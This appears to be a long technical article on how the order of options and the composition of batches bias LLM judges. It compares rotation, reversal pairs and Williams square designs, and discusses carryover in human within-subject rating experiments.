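*BayesBench* proves that rotation cancels position bias exactly if each slot adds a fixed amount to an outcome's probability. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sums an option's scores over four rotations and calls the winner "a position-free choice". That choice can still depend on the order of the options if the bias depends on anything besides the slot.

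Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to three answers:

| Order shown | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA or CAB | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| CBA, BAC or ACB | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Average of all six | 36% | 34% | 30% |

An auditor who rotates ABC gets the same probabilities in all three orders and concludes that A wins and order has no effect. An auditor who rotates CBA also finds perfect agreement, but B wins.

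Rotation can't cancel the effect of a precedence cycle. In this example, A's probability rises by 5 points for each of three conditions that holds (A precedes B, B precedes C, C precedes A) and falls by 5 points for each that doesn't. Every rotation of ABC meets two of the conditions, for a net gain of 5 points, while every rotation of CBA meets only one, for a net loss of 5. The effect survives rotation because rotating a list never reverses its cyclic order. Averaging the results from a single order and its reverse cancels it.

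Real models show the same problem. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave two small Qwen3 models 1,200 four-option questions each. They averaged each model's probabilities over the four rotations of the options, and then over the four rotations of the reversed list. The top option differed between the two averages on 19.3% of questions for the smaller model and 15.3% for the larger. Rotation still reduced disagreement, since single orders from the two sets disagreed on 41.6% and 27.7% of questions, respectively.

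Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, found much the same on two tasks with 20 options. Reversing the list changed about 33% of answers on both tasks, averaged over eleven models. After they averaged over all 20 rotations, reversing the list still changed 13.8% of answers on one task and 18.3% on the other. On a task with two options, rotation removed order dependence completely, because the two rotations are the only possible orders.

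The AnyJev report suggests sorting the options by their text before rotating them, so that every listing of the same options produces the same prompts. This makes the answer reproducible, but the items' cyclic order then depends on the alphabet. A judge with a precedence cycle would still favour some options, and reversing the original list would no longer reveal that bias.

### What each design leaves in the average

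In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan work out exactly which order effects each design removes. For each order of the K items, a model gives every item a probability. The target is each item's average probability over all K! orders. Their error measure, the Brier excess, is the squared difference between a design's average and that target, summed over the items and averaged over random ways of assigning the items to the design. In the example above, rotation puts A's probability 5 percentage points too high and B's 5 too low, or the reverse, so its Brier excess is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

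The Brier excess is named after the Brier score, the squared distance between a set of probabilities and the correct answer. With a random assignment, the expected Brier score of a design's average equals the Brier score of the all-orders average plus the Brier excess.

Yuan and Yuan then split the order effects into components that don't overlap:

- Slot effects depend only on which item is in which slot, and they may differ from item to item. A design removes them if it balances the slots. An item that gains equally from preceding each of the others belongs here too, because that is the same as gaining from an early slot.
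- Precedence cycles are the part of the "which comes first" effects that slots can't explain. There are (K−1)(K−2)/2 independent cycles, which is 3 for four items, 10 for six and 36 for ten. Once the slots balance, a design removes the cycles if it also balances precedence.
- Neighbour effects depend on which items are next to each other, in either order. A design with balanced slots removes them if it balances the neighbours.
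- More complicated effects depend, for example, on the arrangement of several items at once. No design with only K orders removes all of these.

With four items, precedence cycles are the only component that can make the average over the rotations differ from the average over the reversed rotations, so they must account for all the disagreements Khan and colleagues found between the two averages.

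A Williams square does better than rotation only because real models' order effects are mostly of the simpler kinds, which it removes. Both designs remove equally many kinds of effect. With six items, the output can vary with order in 719 independent ways, and each design leaves 119 of them in the average. If all 719 were equally strong, either design would leave 16.6% of the variance due to order, the same share that six random orders leave on average.

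### The blind spot that averaging and auditing share

Many auditors measure order sensitivity by how much a model's outputs disagree across the rotations. The effects that survive in the rotation average are exactly the ones that this audit can't detect. Let f₁, …, f_K be the outputs under the K orders of a design, m their average and μ the average over all K! orders. Then

(1/K) Σ ‖f_j − μ‖² = (1/K) Σ ‖f_j − m‖² + ‖m − μ‖².

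If the auditor assigns the items to the design at random, the left side equals, on average, the total variance due to order. The first term on the right is the disagreement the auditor measures, and the second averages to the Brier excess. Any variance due to order that the measured disagreement misses therefore remains in the average. For the judge with the precedence cycle, the disagreement is zero and the Brier excess equals the total variance due to order.

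In Yuan and Yuan's data on seven models, rotation audits captured 86% to 95% of the variance due to order, and audits with Williams squares captured 91% to 98%. A rotation audit is a reasonable way to find out that a model is sensitive to order, but an audit that finds no effect is weak evidence that the model isn't sensitive. An auditor who has already run the rotations can check for precedence cycles by also running the rotations of the reversed list.

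### Results for seven models and five judges

Yuan and Yuan tested the designs on 500 six-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Seven open models answered each question under six orders per design. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter and estimated the all-orders average from a separate random sample of 64 orders per question. The table shows the Brier excess as a percentage of the total variance due to order.

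| Model | Random orders | Reversal pairs | Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.6 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 16.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-3-30B | 16.7 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.1 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The Williams square left less Brier excess than the other three designs on every model. Compared with rotation, it reduced the excess by 61.2% (0.0050) on Qwen3.8-27B and 40.0% (0.0083) on Gemma-4-31B, the two models for which the researchers had planned this test. On Qwen3.8-27B, the typical error with rotation was about the same as putting one option 6 points too high and another 6 points too low. With the Williams square, it was about 4 points each way. The model's final answers also became more stable.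 Two random assignments of the options led to different answers 14.2% of the time with rotation and 9.7% of the time with Williams squares.

Most of the improvement seems to come from balancing precedence. Using half of the rotations with their reversals balances slots and precedence but not neighbours. This design left 5.9% on Qwen3.8-27B and 7.4% on Gemma-4-31B, only a little more than the Williams square. For three of the models, the researchers also ran all 720 orders for each of 192 questions. The precedence cycles in the rotation average equalled 107% to 139% of the gap between rotation and the Williams square. The figures exceed 100% because the Williams square left slightly more of some other effects than rotation did.

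Rotation gets worse relative to random orders as lists get longer. This is because, for a list of K options, K random orders leave slightly less than 1/K of every effect on average, while rotation always leaves the whole of every precedence cycle. In a test with ten options and 200 questions per model, rotation left more of the variance than ten random orders on six of the seven models, although the difference on Olmo-Hybrid-7B was tiny. On Qwen3.8-27B, rotation left 15.5% of the variance, compared with 9.7% for random orders and 4.2% for the Williams square.

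Five of the models also served as judges, choosing the best of four answers on 500 lists from RewardBench 2. With only 24 orders per list, the researchers could run them all and calculate the Brier excess exactly:

| Judge | Reversal pairs | Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.2 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.4 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 21.4 | 10.8 | 5.6 |
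| Olmo-3-7B | 13.0 | 8.7 | 5.0 |

Four random orders left 21.7% on average. The Williams square again left the least for every judge, and on these short lists rotation beat reversal pairs every time. The judges had to answer immediately with a letter, so the results may not carry over to judges that write out their reasoning before answering.

### Five of eight preregistered criteria failed

Yuan and Yuan fixed eight criteria before the main runs, and the study met three of them.

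| Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams squares reduce Brier excess by at least 20% against rotation and reversal pairs on two models | reductions of 40% to 61% | yes |
| Forecasts of which design does better prove right | 13 of 13 right, but no forecast for another 71 comparisons | yes |
| Forecasts of the list length at which rotation falls behind reversal pairs are at most one step off | 5 of 7 models | yes |
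| Williams squares give higher accuracy than rotation, pooled over seven models | +0.69 points, p = 0.027 against a required 0.01 | no |
| Precedence cycles explain why reversal pairs beat rotation on Qwen3.8-27B | p = 0.146 | no |
| Williams squares reduce judges' Brier scores, and precedence effects predict results under a new prompt | Brier scores fell on 3 of 3 judges, but the prediction failed | no |
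| Forecasts rank the designs by remaining error | rank correlation 0.19, against 0.33 for a simpler rule | no |
| Forecasts get worse if they ignore precedence cycles | 8 of 8 right either way | no |

The first row is good evidence that Williams squares come closer to the all-orders average. The two successful forecasts add little evidence, because simple rules predicted the results just as well. For example, always predicting that rotation beats random orders on lists of up to six items would have been right in all 14 cases.

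The missed accuracy criterion matters most to someone choosing a design. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy was 64.0% without averaging, 68.9% with rotation and 69.6% with Williams squares, so most of the gain came from averaging over several orders rather than from the choice of design. For an even number of items, a Williams square needs no more orders than rotation, so it is still the better default, but it is unlikely to make a judge noticeably more accurate than rotation would.

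### The random starting assignment

A Williams square is a fixed grid of numbers, so each item must be assigned a number. Yuan and Yuan assign them at random for each question. Each of the K orders, taken alone, is then equally likely to be any of the K! possible orders, so every design in the table, including rotation, gives an average that is correct in expectation. Random assignment doesn't remove the error that rotation leaves in a single list, but it prevents that error from favouring the same items every time.

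Suppose six systems answer every question and a script always rotates their answers from the same starting order. On every question, system 2's answer then comes right after system 1's in five of the six orders. If system 1 is very good and the judge marks an answer down when it follows a very good one, system 2 loses points however many questions are added. If the starting order is randomized for each question, every other system is equally likely to follow system 1.

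In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had judges score lists of four answers under seven predetermined orders, the same seven for every list, instead of drawing orders at random. Seven orders can't put each answer in every slot equally often, because seven is not a multiple of four. They also can't put each answer ahead of every other answer exactly half the time, because seven is odd. The resulting imbalance affects the same positions in the original order for every list. Accuracy still rose by 5.17 points for GPT-5.4 and 7.00 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with a single call in the original order. Some of that gain may come from averaging out the judge's own randomness, and a comparison with seven calls in the same order would have tested this.

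One random assignment sets all K orders for a list, so the unit of randomization is the whole set of orders. An audit of 200 six-item lists with one Williams square each makes 1,200 calls, but its standard error should be computed from the 200 list averages. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, should also resample whole sets. This is because resampling single orders from a Williams square destroys its balance, as Li and Ding point out in their work on batch scoring.

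Randomizing the direction of rotation can also make a precedence cycle detectable without extra calls. Suppose three systems, A, B and C, answer 200 questions, and the auditor can make only three calls per question. For each question, the auditor flips a coin to choose whether to rotate ABC or CBA. A permutation test that redraws these flips can then check whether the direction affects A's average score on each question. Cycles that help A on some questions and hurt it on others may cancel out, so the test could miss them.

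### Stable answers and correct answers

A design with a low Brier excess comes close to the judge's own average over all orders, but that average can still be wrong, as can the order-averaged win rate. Yuan and Yuan's results for Llama-3.1-8B as a judge show that greater stability can bring almost no gain in accuracy. On the lists where order affected this judge's choice, two random assignments led to different winners 23.5% of the time with rotation and 19.7% with Williams squares, but accuracy rose by only 0.06 percentage points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rate fell by a similar amount, from 12.0% to 8.7%, and accuracy rose by 3 points.

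## Judges that score many items in one context

A judge scoring the twelfth item in a batch has usually read the whole batch and written eleven verdicts already. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so any of those items and verdicts can influence the twelfth verdict, and the no-interference condition fails.

### How much the rest of the batch matters

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models judge 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25, then judge the same items again in new random batches. The new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions when the models flagged harmful comments or graded short student answers. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction, changed at most 4% to 8%. On an easier task, rating reviews by stars, new batches changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

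They also separately redrew the other items in the batch, the order of those items, and the slot of the item being scored. On an underlying score scale, the order of the other items accounted for 42% to 69% of the difference between batches, and the item's own slot for 9% to 32%. The choice of other items accounted for 11% to 22%, which averaging over reorderings of the same batch cannot remove. After a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, more than half of the changed decisions still differed.

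To test how neighbouring items influence a verdict, Xie and Alanwar edited the judge's context just before it gave one. Replacing only the judge's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts of neighbouring items changed 9% to 26%. So a strong neighbouring item can affect a judge's decision even if the verdict on that item stays the same.

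Accuracy figures can hide all this. If a judge is wrong on 30% of items in each of two runs, the runs can disagree on 0% to 60% of items. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) compared judging research papers in batches of 20 with judging them alone. For one literature review, batching raised Llama-3.3-70B's F2 score (an accuracy measure that penalizes missed papers most) from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it corrected the decision on only 29 papers and made it wrong on 85. Across five reviews, batching changed 6% to 27% of this model's decisions. The study used a single random shuffle, so its results don't separate the effect of batching from the effect of that particular shuffle.

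In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), batching several grading criteria into one call also lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of two judges more permissive.

### Why the batch is the unit of randomization

One shuffle determines the position and neighbours of every item in a batch, so the whole batch counts as a single draw. An audit with 200 separately shuffled batches of 30 items therefore has 200 independent draws, even though it collects 6,000 verdicts.

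Treating the 6,000 verdicts as independent can make the margin of error far too small. If every pair of verdicts in the same batch has a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the overall acceptance rate is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 times what it would be if the verdicts were independent. To compare two groups of proposals, the auditor should calculate the difference between their acceptance rates in each batch and base the margin of error on the variance of those 200 differences. A lenient batch raises both groups' acceptance rates, so much of its effect cancels in the difference.

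When items are also assigned to batches at random, the unit of randomization is larger than a single batch. Moving an item into one batch pushes another item out, so the batches are not independent draws, and randomly dividing 2,000 items into 80 batches once is strictly a single draw.

### Carryover in three judges

Li and Ding showed their 30 proposals to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 66.6% of proposals that followed an acceptance and 73.0% of those that followed a rejection, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9, computed by resampling whole batches).

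Randomizing the order doesn't by itself show that the previous verdict caused this gap, because the verdicts weren't randomized. Suppose a judge ignores order and always accepts the same 21 of the 30 proposals. After accepting one, it would accept 20 of the other 29 (69.0%), and after rejecting one, it would accept 21 of the other 29 (72.4%). The gap is 1/29, or 3.4 points, even though there is no carryover. No judge without order effects can produce a larger gap in this direction in the long run. Gemini's whole interval lies beyond this limit, so order did affect its verdicts.

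An auditor can run an exact test of this without a statistical model by keeping each proposal's verdict within its batch, redrawing the order of every batch and recomputing the gap. The redraws include the 3.4 points and any differences in leniency between batches. Rejecting the null hypothesis would show that order matters, but not whether the previous verdict, the previous text or the slot was responsible.

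Carryover may not have the same direction in every setting. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed judges a random low score, labeled as an earlier score for the same work. Seven out of eight judges then gave lower scores, moving towards the earlier one. In a batch, however, the earlier score belongs to a different item.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, put 5 to 50 earlier yes-or-no verdicts into the conversation and concluded that most of the 12 models drifted towards the majority verdict. The results are hard to interpret because, as the paper defines its score, the average after mostly "no" verdicts means that "no" became 11 points less likely. A follow-up on two models also found that "yes" became more likely whether the earlier verdicts were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts change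 later ones, but it doesn't settle the direction of the change.

### Li and Ding's model

Li and Ding describe a judge's verdicts with a logistic model. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log-odds of 2 mean 88%. In its simplest version, the log-odds that the judge accepts proposal v in batch t are

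θ_v + β × (previous verdict) + γ × (first slot) + u_t.

- θ_v is the quality of the proposal as this judge sees it.
- The previous verdict is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, so β is the effect of following an acceptance. For Gemini, β was −0.53. A proposal with a 70% chance after a rejection would have a 58% chance after an acceptance in the same batch.
- The first-slot term is 1 for the opening proposal, which has no predecessor, and 0 for the others. γ was −0.53 for Gemini and +1.88 for Claude.
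- u_t is the leniency of the batch, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its variance was 0.45 for Gemini, 1.17 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.42 for Claude.

An acceptance made the next acceptance less likely for all three judges. The fitted effect is larger than the raw gap suggests, partly because a lenient batch contains more acceptances throughout, which hides some of this negative carryover. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, Li and Ding fitted a version that includes the last three verdicts.

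They then tested the fitted models on 100 new batches of the same proposals. For each judge, they simulated 500 datasets under the new orders and compared them with the real verdicts. One quantity they compared was how often a rejection was followed by an acceptance two places later. The 95% prediction intervals covered 34 of 36 such frequencies, and both misses were for GPT-5.4-mini. The intervals were only 1.3 to 5.5 points wide, so the high coverage was not due to vague predictions.

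This is good evidence that the models reproduce the sequences of acceptances and rejections for these proposals. It is weaker evidence for the log-odds scale, because the frequencies pool all 30 proposals and another curve between quality and acceptance might fit them just as well. The model also assumes that the context affects a verdict only through earlier verdicts, the slot and the batch's leniency. Xie and Alanwar found that neighbours' texts also affect verdicts, though they tested other models and tasks.

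### Finding the best item

Averaging each proposal's verdicts over random orders is usually enough to find the best one. Li and Ding prove that, under the simplest version of their model, the chance of picking the proposal with the highest θ approaches 1 as the number of batches grows. Their proof requires the top two acceptance rates to differ by more than

|β| / (V × (1 − tanh(|β|/4))²),

where V is the number of proposals in a batch. With Gemini's β and 30 proposals, this is about 2.3 points. The margin is needed because a proposal never follows itself, so each one has a slightly different set of possible predecessors.

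A Williams square, which balances slots and predecessors, can make the average more precise, but the gain is small and depends on the judge. In simulations with six items, Li and Ding compared it with independent random orders:

| Simulated judge | 6 batches | 12 batches | 18 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Claude, strong first-slot effect | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| Based on Gemini, nearly equal slots | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

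The figures are changes in the percentage of simulations in which the average picked the best item, each with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The judge based on Claude accepted 91% of equally good items in the first slot and 42% in the second, so balancing the slots reduced noise. In longer batches, the first slot matters less and the gain is smaller. The Williams square did little for the fitted model, which already adjusts for the slot and the previous verdict.

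### How averages can mislead about mean quality

Comparing groups is harder. Suppose that order has no effect at all and group A contains two proposals with log-odds of 1 and 3, while both proposals in group B have log-odds of 2. The groups have the same mean quality on this scale, but their acceptance rates differ:

| Group | Log-odds | Chances of acceptance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 73.1% and 95.3% | 84.2% |
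| B | 2 and 2 | 88.1% and 88.1% | 88.1% |

Group B's average is 3.9 points higher because the curve from log-odds to probability flattens near 100%. In group A, the better proposal gains less from being above the mean than the weaker one loses from being below it.

A short expansion shows how large the difference is. Let σ be the logistic curve, μ the group's mean log-odds and d a proposal's distance from that mean. Then

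σ(μ + d) ≈ σ(μ) + σ′(μ)d + ½σ″(μ)d².

Over the group, d averages to zero and d² averages to the variance s². Two groups with the same mean therefore differ in acceptance rate by about

½σ″(μ)(s_A² − s_B²).

σ″(μ) equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the probability at the mean. Here p is 0.881, so σ″(μ) is −0.080. The variances are 1 and 0, which gives a difference of −4.0 points, close to the exact −3.9. Below an acceptance rate of 50%, σ″ is positive, so the more varied group has the advantage.

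For a batch, Li and Ding replace σ with its average over all the contexts that random ordering can produce. Their theorem has the same curvature term, plus smaller terms for skewness and for the effect of items on each other. Random orders and more batches don't remove the curvature term. A Williams square doesn't remove it either, because it reduces noise without changing the curve.

Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal mean log-odds but standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.11. A test on the averages at the 5% level found a difference between the groups in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and in 54.9% with 150. Their model's Wald test, which divides the estimated difference in mean log-odds by its standard error, found a difference in 3.8% to 5.5% of simulations. When the groups had equal spread but differed in mean quality, both tests found the difference about equally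 often.

### Two different estimands

Those rejections are false positives if the null hypothesis is that the groups have equal mean log-odds, but not if it is that they have equal acceptance rates. In the simulation the more varied group really was accepted slightly more often, and a test of acceptance rates should detect that difference more often as the number of batches grows.

The difference between groups in average acceptance rate is a well-defined estimand without any statistical model. Each item's acceptance probability is averaged over all orders of the batch, and these probabilities are then averaged within each group. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar average of an item's scores over orders and calls it the "order-marginal". If every order is equally likely, the observed difference is an unbiased estimate of this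 estimand, no matter how many earlier items affect the judge's decision. The batches must still not affect one another, and the judge must stay the same. The result applies to these items judged together, and an item's acceptance rate could change if it were judged with different items.

Mean quality in log-odds is defined only within a model. The acceptance rates in the small example fit a probit model equally well, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal distribution. On the probit scale, group A's mean is 1.14 and group B's is 1.18, so the groups no longer tie. We cannot tell from the verdicts which scale measures quality. Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, makes the general point that random assignment does not imply that a logistic model is true. Here, the shuffle makes an item's context independent of its quality, but we still have to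 assume the shape of the curve.

Freedman also shows that, even when the model is correct, a logistic coefficient can differ from the difference between the log-odds of two average rates, because taking the log-odds of an average gives a different result from averaging the log-odds. In one simulation, the true difference was 0.94, but the coefficient averaged 1.13. Using the fitted model to predict the two average rates and then comparing their log-odds gave 0.94. *Randomization-based Z-estimation for evaluating average and individual treatment effects* (2024) restates the result. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish order-averaged probabilities from modelled quality in pairwise judging.

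A comparison of two statistical methods shows why the choice matters. Li and Ding asked the three judges whether pairs of statistical terms were meaningfully related. One method, GNC-lasso, had selected 15 of the pairs, and an older method had selected the other 15. Positive numbers favour GNC-lasso:

| Judge | Difference in acceptance rate | p | Difference in mean log-odds | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
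| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | below 10⁻¹² | +2.30 | below 10⁻¹² |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points | 0.31 | +1.16 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points | 3 × 10⁻¹² | −0.18 | 0.24 |

Li and Ding call Gemini's difference in acceptance rates wrong and the model's inconclusive result correct, because an earlier human assessment favoured GNC-lasso. But Gemini did accept more of the older method's pairs, and the average reflects this accurately. The human assessment is also not an independent standard, because it comes from the paper that introduced GNC-lasso, and that paper shares an author with Li and Ding's study.

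The log-odds are hard to estimate here because Gemini gave the same verdict in every batch on 60% of the pairs. A pair that a judge accepts 160 times out of 160 could have log-odds of 6 or 16, and the data can hardly distinguish the two. Li and Ding add a prior distribution to keep such estimates finite, so the group mean depends partly on that prior. The tiny p-values come from resampling batches, so they describe only these 30 pairs. A claim about the two methods in general would need more pairs and a standard error that accounts for variation between pairs.

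The acceptance rate is the right estimand when people will act on the judge's decisions. A funder who uses a judge to screen proposals wants to know how many from each group will reach the human panel. Mean log-odds are more useful when the cutoff is incidental, such as when a lenient judge accepts nearly everything and a researcher wants to know which group it rates higher. The researcher then needs a reason to trust the log-odds scale and enough items on which the verdicts were not unanimous. Freedman advises comparing the raw rates before fitting a model and, if the model changes the conclusion, finding out why. For Claude and Gemini, that would mean looking at each pair's acceptance rate.

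### Random orders do not randomize the groups

Randomizing the order of items does not justify testing a group difference by shuffling the group labels. A permutation test repeats the random assignment used in the experiment, which here is the order of the items in each batch. The experiment did not randomize which method selected a pair of terms or which group a proposal belongs to. There are about 155 million ways to split 30 items into two groups of 15, but the experiment could have produced only the actual split.

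Redrawing the orders can't test the group difference either. Under the sharp null that order changes no verdict, every item keeps its verdict in each redraw, so the difference stays the same. The auditor can instead use the variation between batches to estimate a margin of error for the difference for these items.

Shuffling labels is valid when the researcher assigned them at random. Suppose a researcher has 30 questions and randomly chooses 15 to answer with one prompt and 15 with another. The researcher can then redraw that assignment to test whether the choice of prompt affected any verdict. This works even if the judge reads all 30 answers in one batch, because under the null hypothesis that the prompt affected no verdict, each question would have received the same verdict with any assignment.

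## Experiments on human raters and the problem of carryover

An auditor can clear an AI judge's context by starting a new call, but a human rater who has compared two answers may remember them and repeat the first verdict when the same pair appears in the other order. The potential outcomes W_i(1) and W_i(0) are both defined for a rater seeing the pair for the first time, so the auditor can never observe both for the same rater.

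### One order per rater, or both

The safest design shows each rater only one order, as happens with voters when a lottery sets the order of names on a ballot. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected labels for the same tweets under five conditions. Two of these differed mainly in whether the question about hate speech or the one about offensive language came first. Because this design compares different people, the researchers also checked that the annotators in each condition had similar demographics.

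Differences between people add noise, but an auditor can remove much of it by giving each rater both conditions and comparing their two responses. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, notes that a within-subjects design with k conditions can often match the power of a design in which each person sees only one condition, with fewer than 1/k as many people. However, the first condition can change the response to the second in three ways. People get better with practice. They also become sensitized, meaning they notice what differs between the conditions and may guess the purpose of the study, as a rater might after seeing two answers trade places. Finally, the effect of the first condition may carry over into the second.

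The psychologist E. C. Poulton warned in 1973 that experimenters should ordinarily avoid giving people several conditions, or should back up the results with an experiment that gives each person only one. Greenwald replied that giving someone a single condition also creates a context, and that the better design is the one closer to the setting where the results will apply. Someone who labels hundreds of items in a sitting judges only the first without having seen others, so a fresh rater's verdict may be the wrong estimand for that job.

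If there are many pairs, the auditor can have each rater judge every pair once and flip a separate coin for each rater and pair to set the order. Each pair then appears in both orders, but to different raters. An earlier pair can still influence a later verdict, but this doesn't bias the estimated order effect, because the later pair's coin flip is independent of everything that came before. The influence can make a rater's verdicts depend on each other, so the auditor should compute the standard error from one average per rater.

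People also change their minds when the order stays the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, in random order and with 80 hidden repeats. One changed 24% of the repeated labels and the other 16%. If they recognized some of the repeats, fresh judgments would probably have varied more. A human swap audit can therefore count too many changed verdicts because of this noise, or too few because raters remember their earlier answers.

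### The two-period design

Suppose raters score two answers, A and B, on a nine-point scale like the one in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, where 7 means usable without edits. A random half score A first, and the rest score B first. Let τ be A's average score minus B's when each is scored first. Let a be the average change in B's score caused by scoring A first, and b the average change in A's score caused by scoring B first.

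Raters who start with A give an average difference of τ − a, because the carryover is in the score they subtract. Raters who start with B give τ + b. The counterbalanced estimate is the average of the two:

τ + (b − a)/2.

Take a true difference of 0.5, with a = −0.6 and b = 0, so that B loses 0.6 points when it follows A but A is unaffected by B:

| Sequence | First score | Second score | A minus B |
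|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | A: 6.5 | B: 5.4 | 1.1 |
| B then A | B: 6.0 | A: 6.5 | 0.5 |

The estimate is 0.8, which is 60% too large even though the design is perfectly balanced. Adding raters would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

If B lowered A's score by 0.6 as well, the second row would be −0.1 and the average would be 0.5 again. Tiredness likewise cancels if it lowers whichever score comes second by the same amount. Psychologists call unequal effects between the two orders asymmetrical transfer, and they are why Greenwald calls counterbalancing only a partial solution to carryover.

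Carryover is likely to be unequal when raters judge each item by contrast with the one before. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones than they might have given after more objective ones. If A is the more subjective text, contrast lowers B's score when B follows A (a is negative) and raises A's score when A follows B (b is positive), so the counterbalanced estimate exaggerates the difference. If raters instead move the second score towards the first, a is positive and b is negative, and the estimate is too small.

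The formula also shows how memory affects a human swap audit. Here condition A shows u first, condition B shows v first, and the outcome is 1 if u wins, so τ is the order effect t. Suppose a share m of raters repeat their first verdict, regardless of their own order effect, and the others judge afresh. Then a = mt and b = −mt, so the audit estimates (1 − m)t. If the true order effect is 0.2 and half of the raters repeat their verdict, the estimate is 0.1. If all of them do, the estimate is zero whatever the true effect. Randomizing which order comes first doesn't remove this error, because the carryover has opposite signs in the two sequences.

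In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) derived the same bias for a more general setting, in which the effect and the carryover can vary from person to person and the two groups can have different sizes. Individual carryover can be large without causing bias, as long as its average is the same in both sequences. They call b − a the carryover gap, and their formal definition also includes any change in the effect itself between the two periods. Greenwald also raised this problem, noting that practice can make one condition more effective without changing the other.

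### Using only the first period

The first scores come from raters who were randomly assigned to A or B and had not yet scored anything, so comparing these scores gives an unbiased estimate of τ whatever happens later. In the example, the estimate is 6.5 − 6.0 = 0.5. But an auditor who uses only the first scores discards half of the data and can no longer compare each rater's scores for A and B.

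The first-period estimate loses more precision the more similar a rater's two scores tend to be. If all scores have the same variance and a rater's two scores have a correlation of r, the first-period estimate has 2/(1 − r) times the variance of the counterbalanced one. It therefore needs twice as many raters for the same precision if r is 0, and four times as many if r is 0.5.

Liu and Zhang illustrate this with a survey by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston. On a three-point scale, 453 respondents rated their support for government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", with the two questions in random order. Using both answers from each respondent, support for "welfare" was 0.278 points lower (standard error 0.033). Using only the first answers, it was 0.289 points lower (standard error 0.070). A design that uses only first answers needs about 4.6 times as many respondents to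 match the precision of the full design.

To calculate the estimate for the full design, Liu and Zhang average the within-person differences in each sequence and then average the two results. The variance is

¼ (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s² and n are the variance of the differences and the number of people in each sequence. This applies Neyman's approach to one difference per person. A paired t-test gives almost the same answer when the groups are equal. With unequal groups, it gives the larger sequence more weight, so a general drop in the second period no longer cancels. When Liu and Zhang duplicated one group of respondents to create a two-to-one split, the t-test's estimate was off by 3%.

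A biased estimate can still be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased but noisy one. With the standard errors in this survey, the full design has the lower mean squared error if the carryover gap is smaller than about 0.12 points. The auditor would need to know the size of the gap to use this rule.

### Why testing for carryover first is unsafe

The two-stage procedure first estimates the carryover gap from the data. In the second period, the expected difference between A and B is τ + b − a, so subtracting the first-period difference gives an estimate of the gap, which in the example is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. The analyst then tests this estimate, using only the first period if it is significant and both periods if it isn't.

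This was a common way to analyse crossover trials, in which each patient receives two treatments in turn, until Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that its confidence intervals were unreliable. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, found the procedure still in use more than 30 years later and repeated the case against it with a simple simulation.

The carryover test usually misses gaps large enough to matter. The estimate of τ compares each person with themselves, which removes stable differences between people. The carryover test compares the total of the two scores between groups of different people, so those differences remain. In the welfare survey, a test with 80% power could detect a treatment effect as small as 0.20 points from the first period alone, but a carryover gap only if it was at least 0.34 points. Any gap above 0.12 points makes the first-period estimate the better choice.

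Liu and Zhang also subtracted 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who got the "welfare" question first. This artificial carryover reduces the pooled estimate from 0.278 to 0.178 points, but the test still finds no significant gap.

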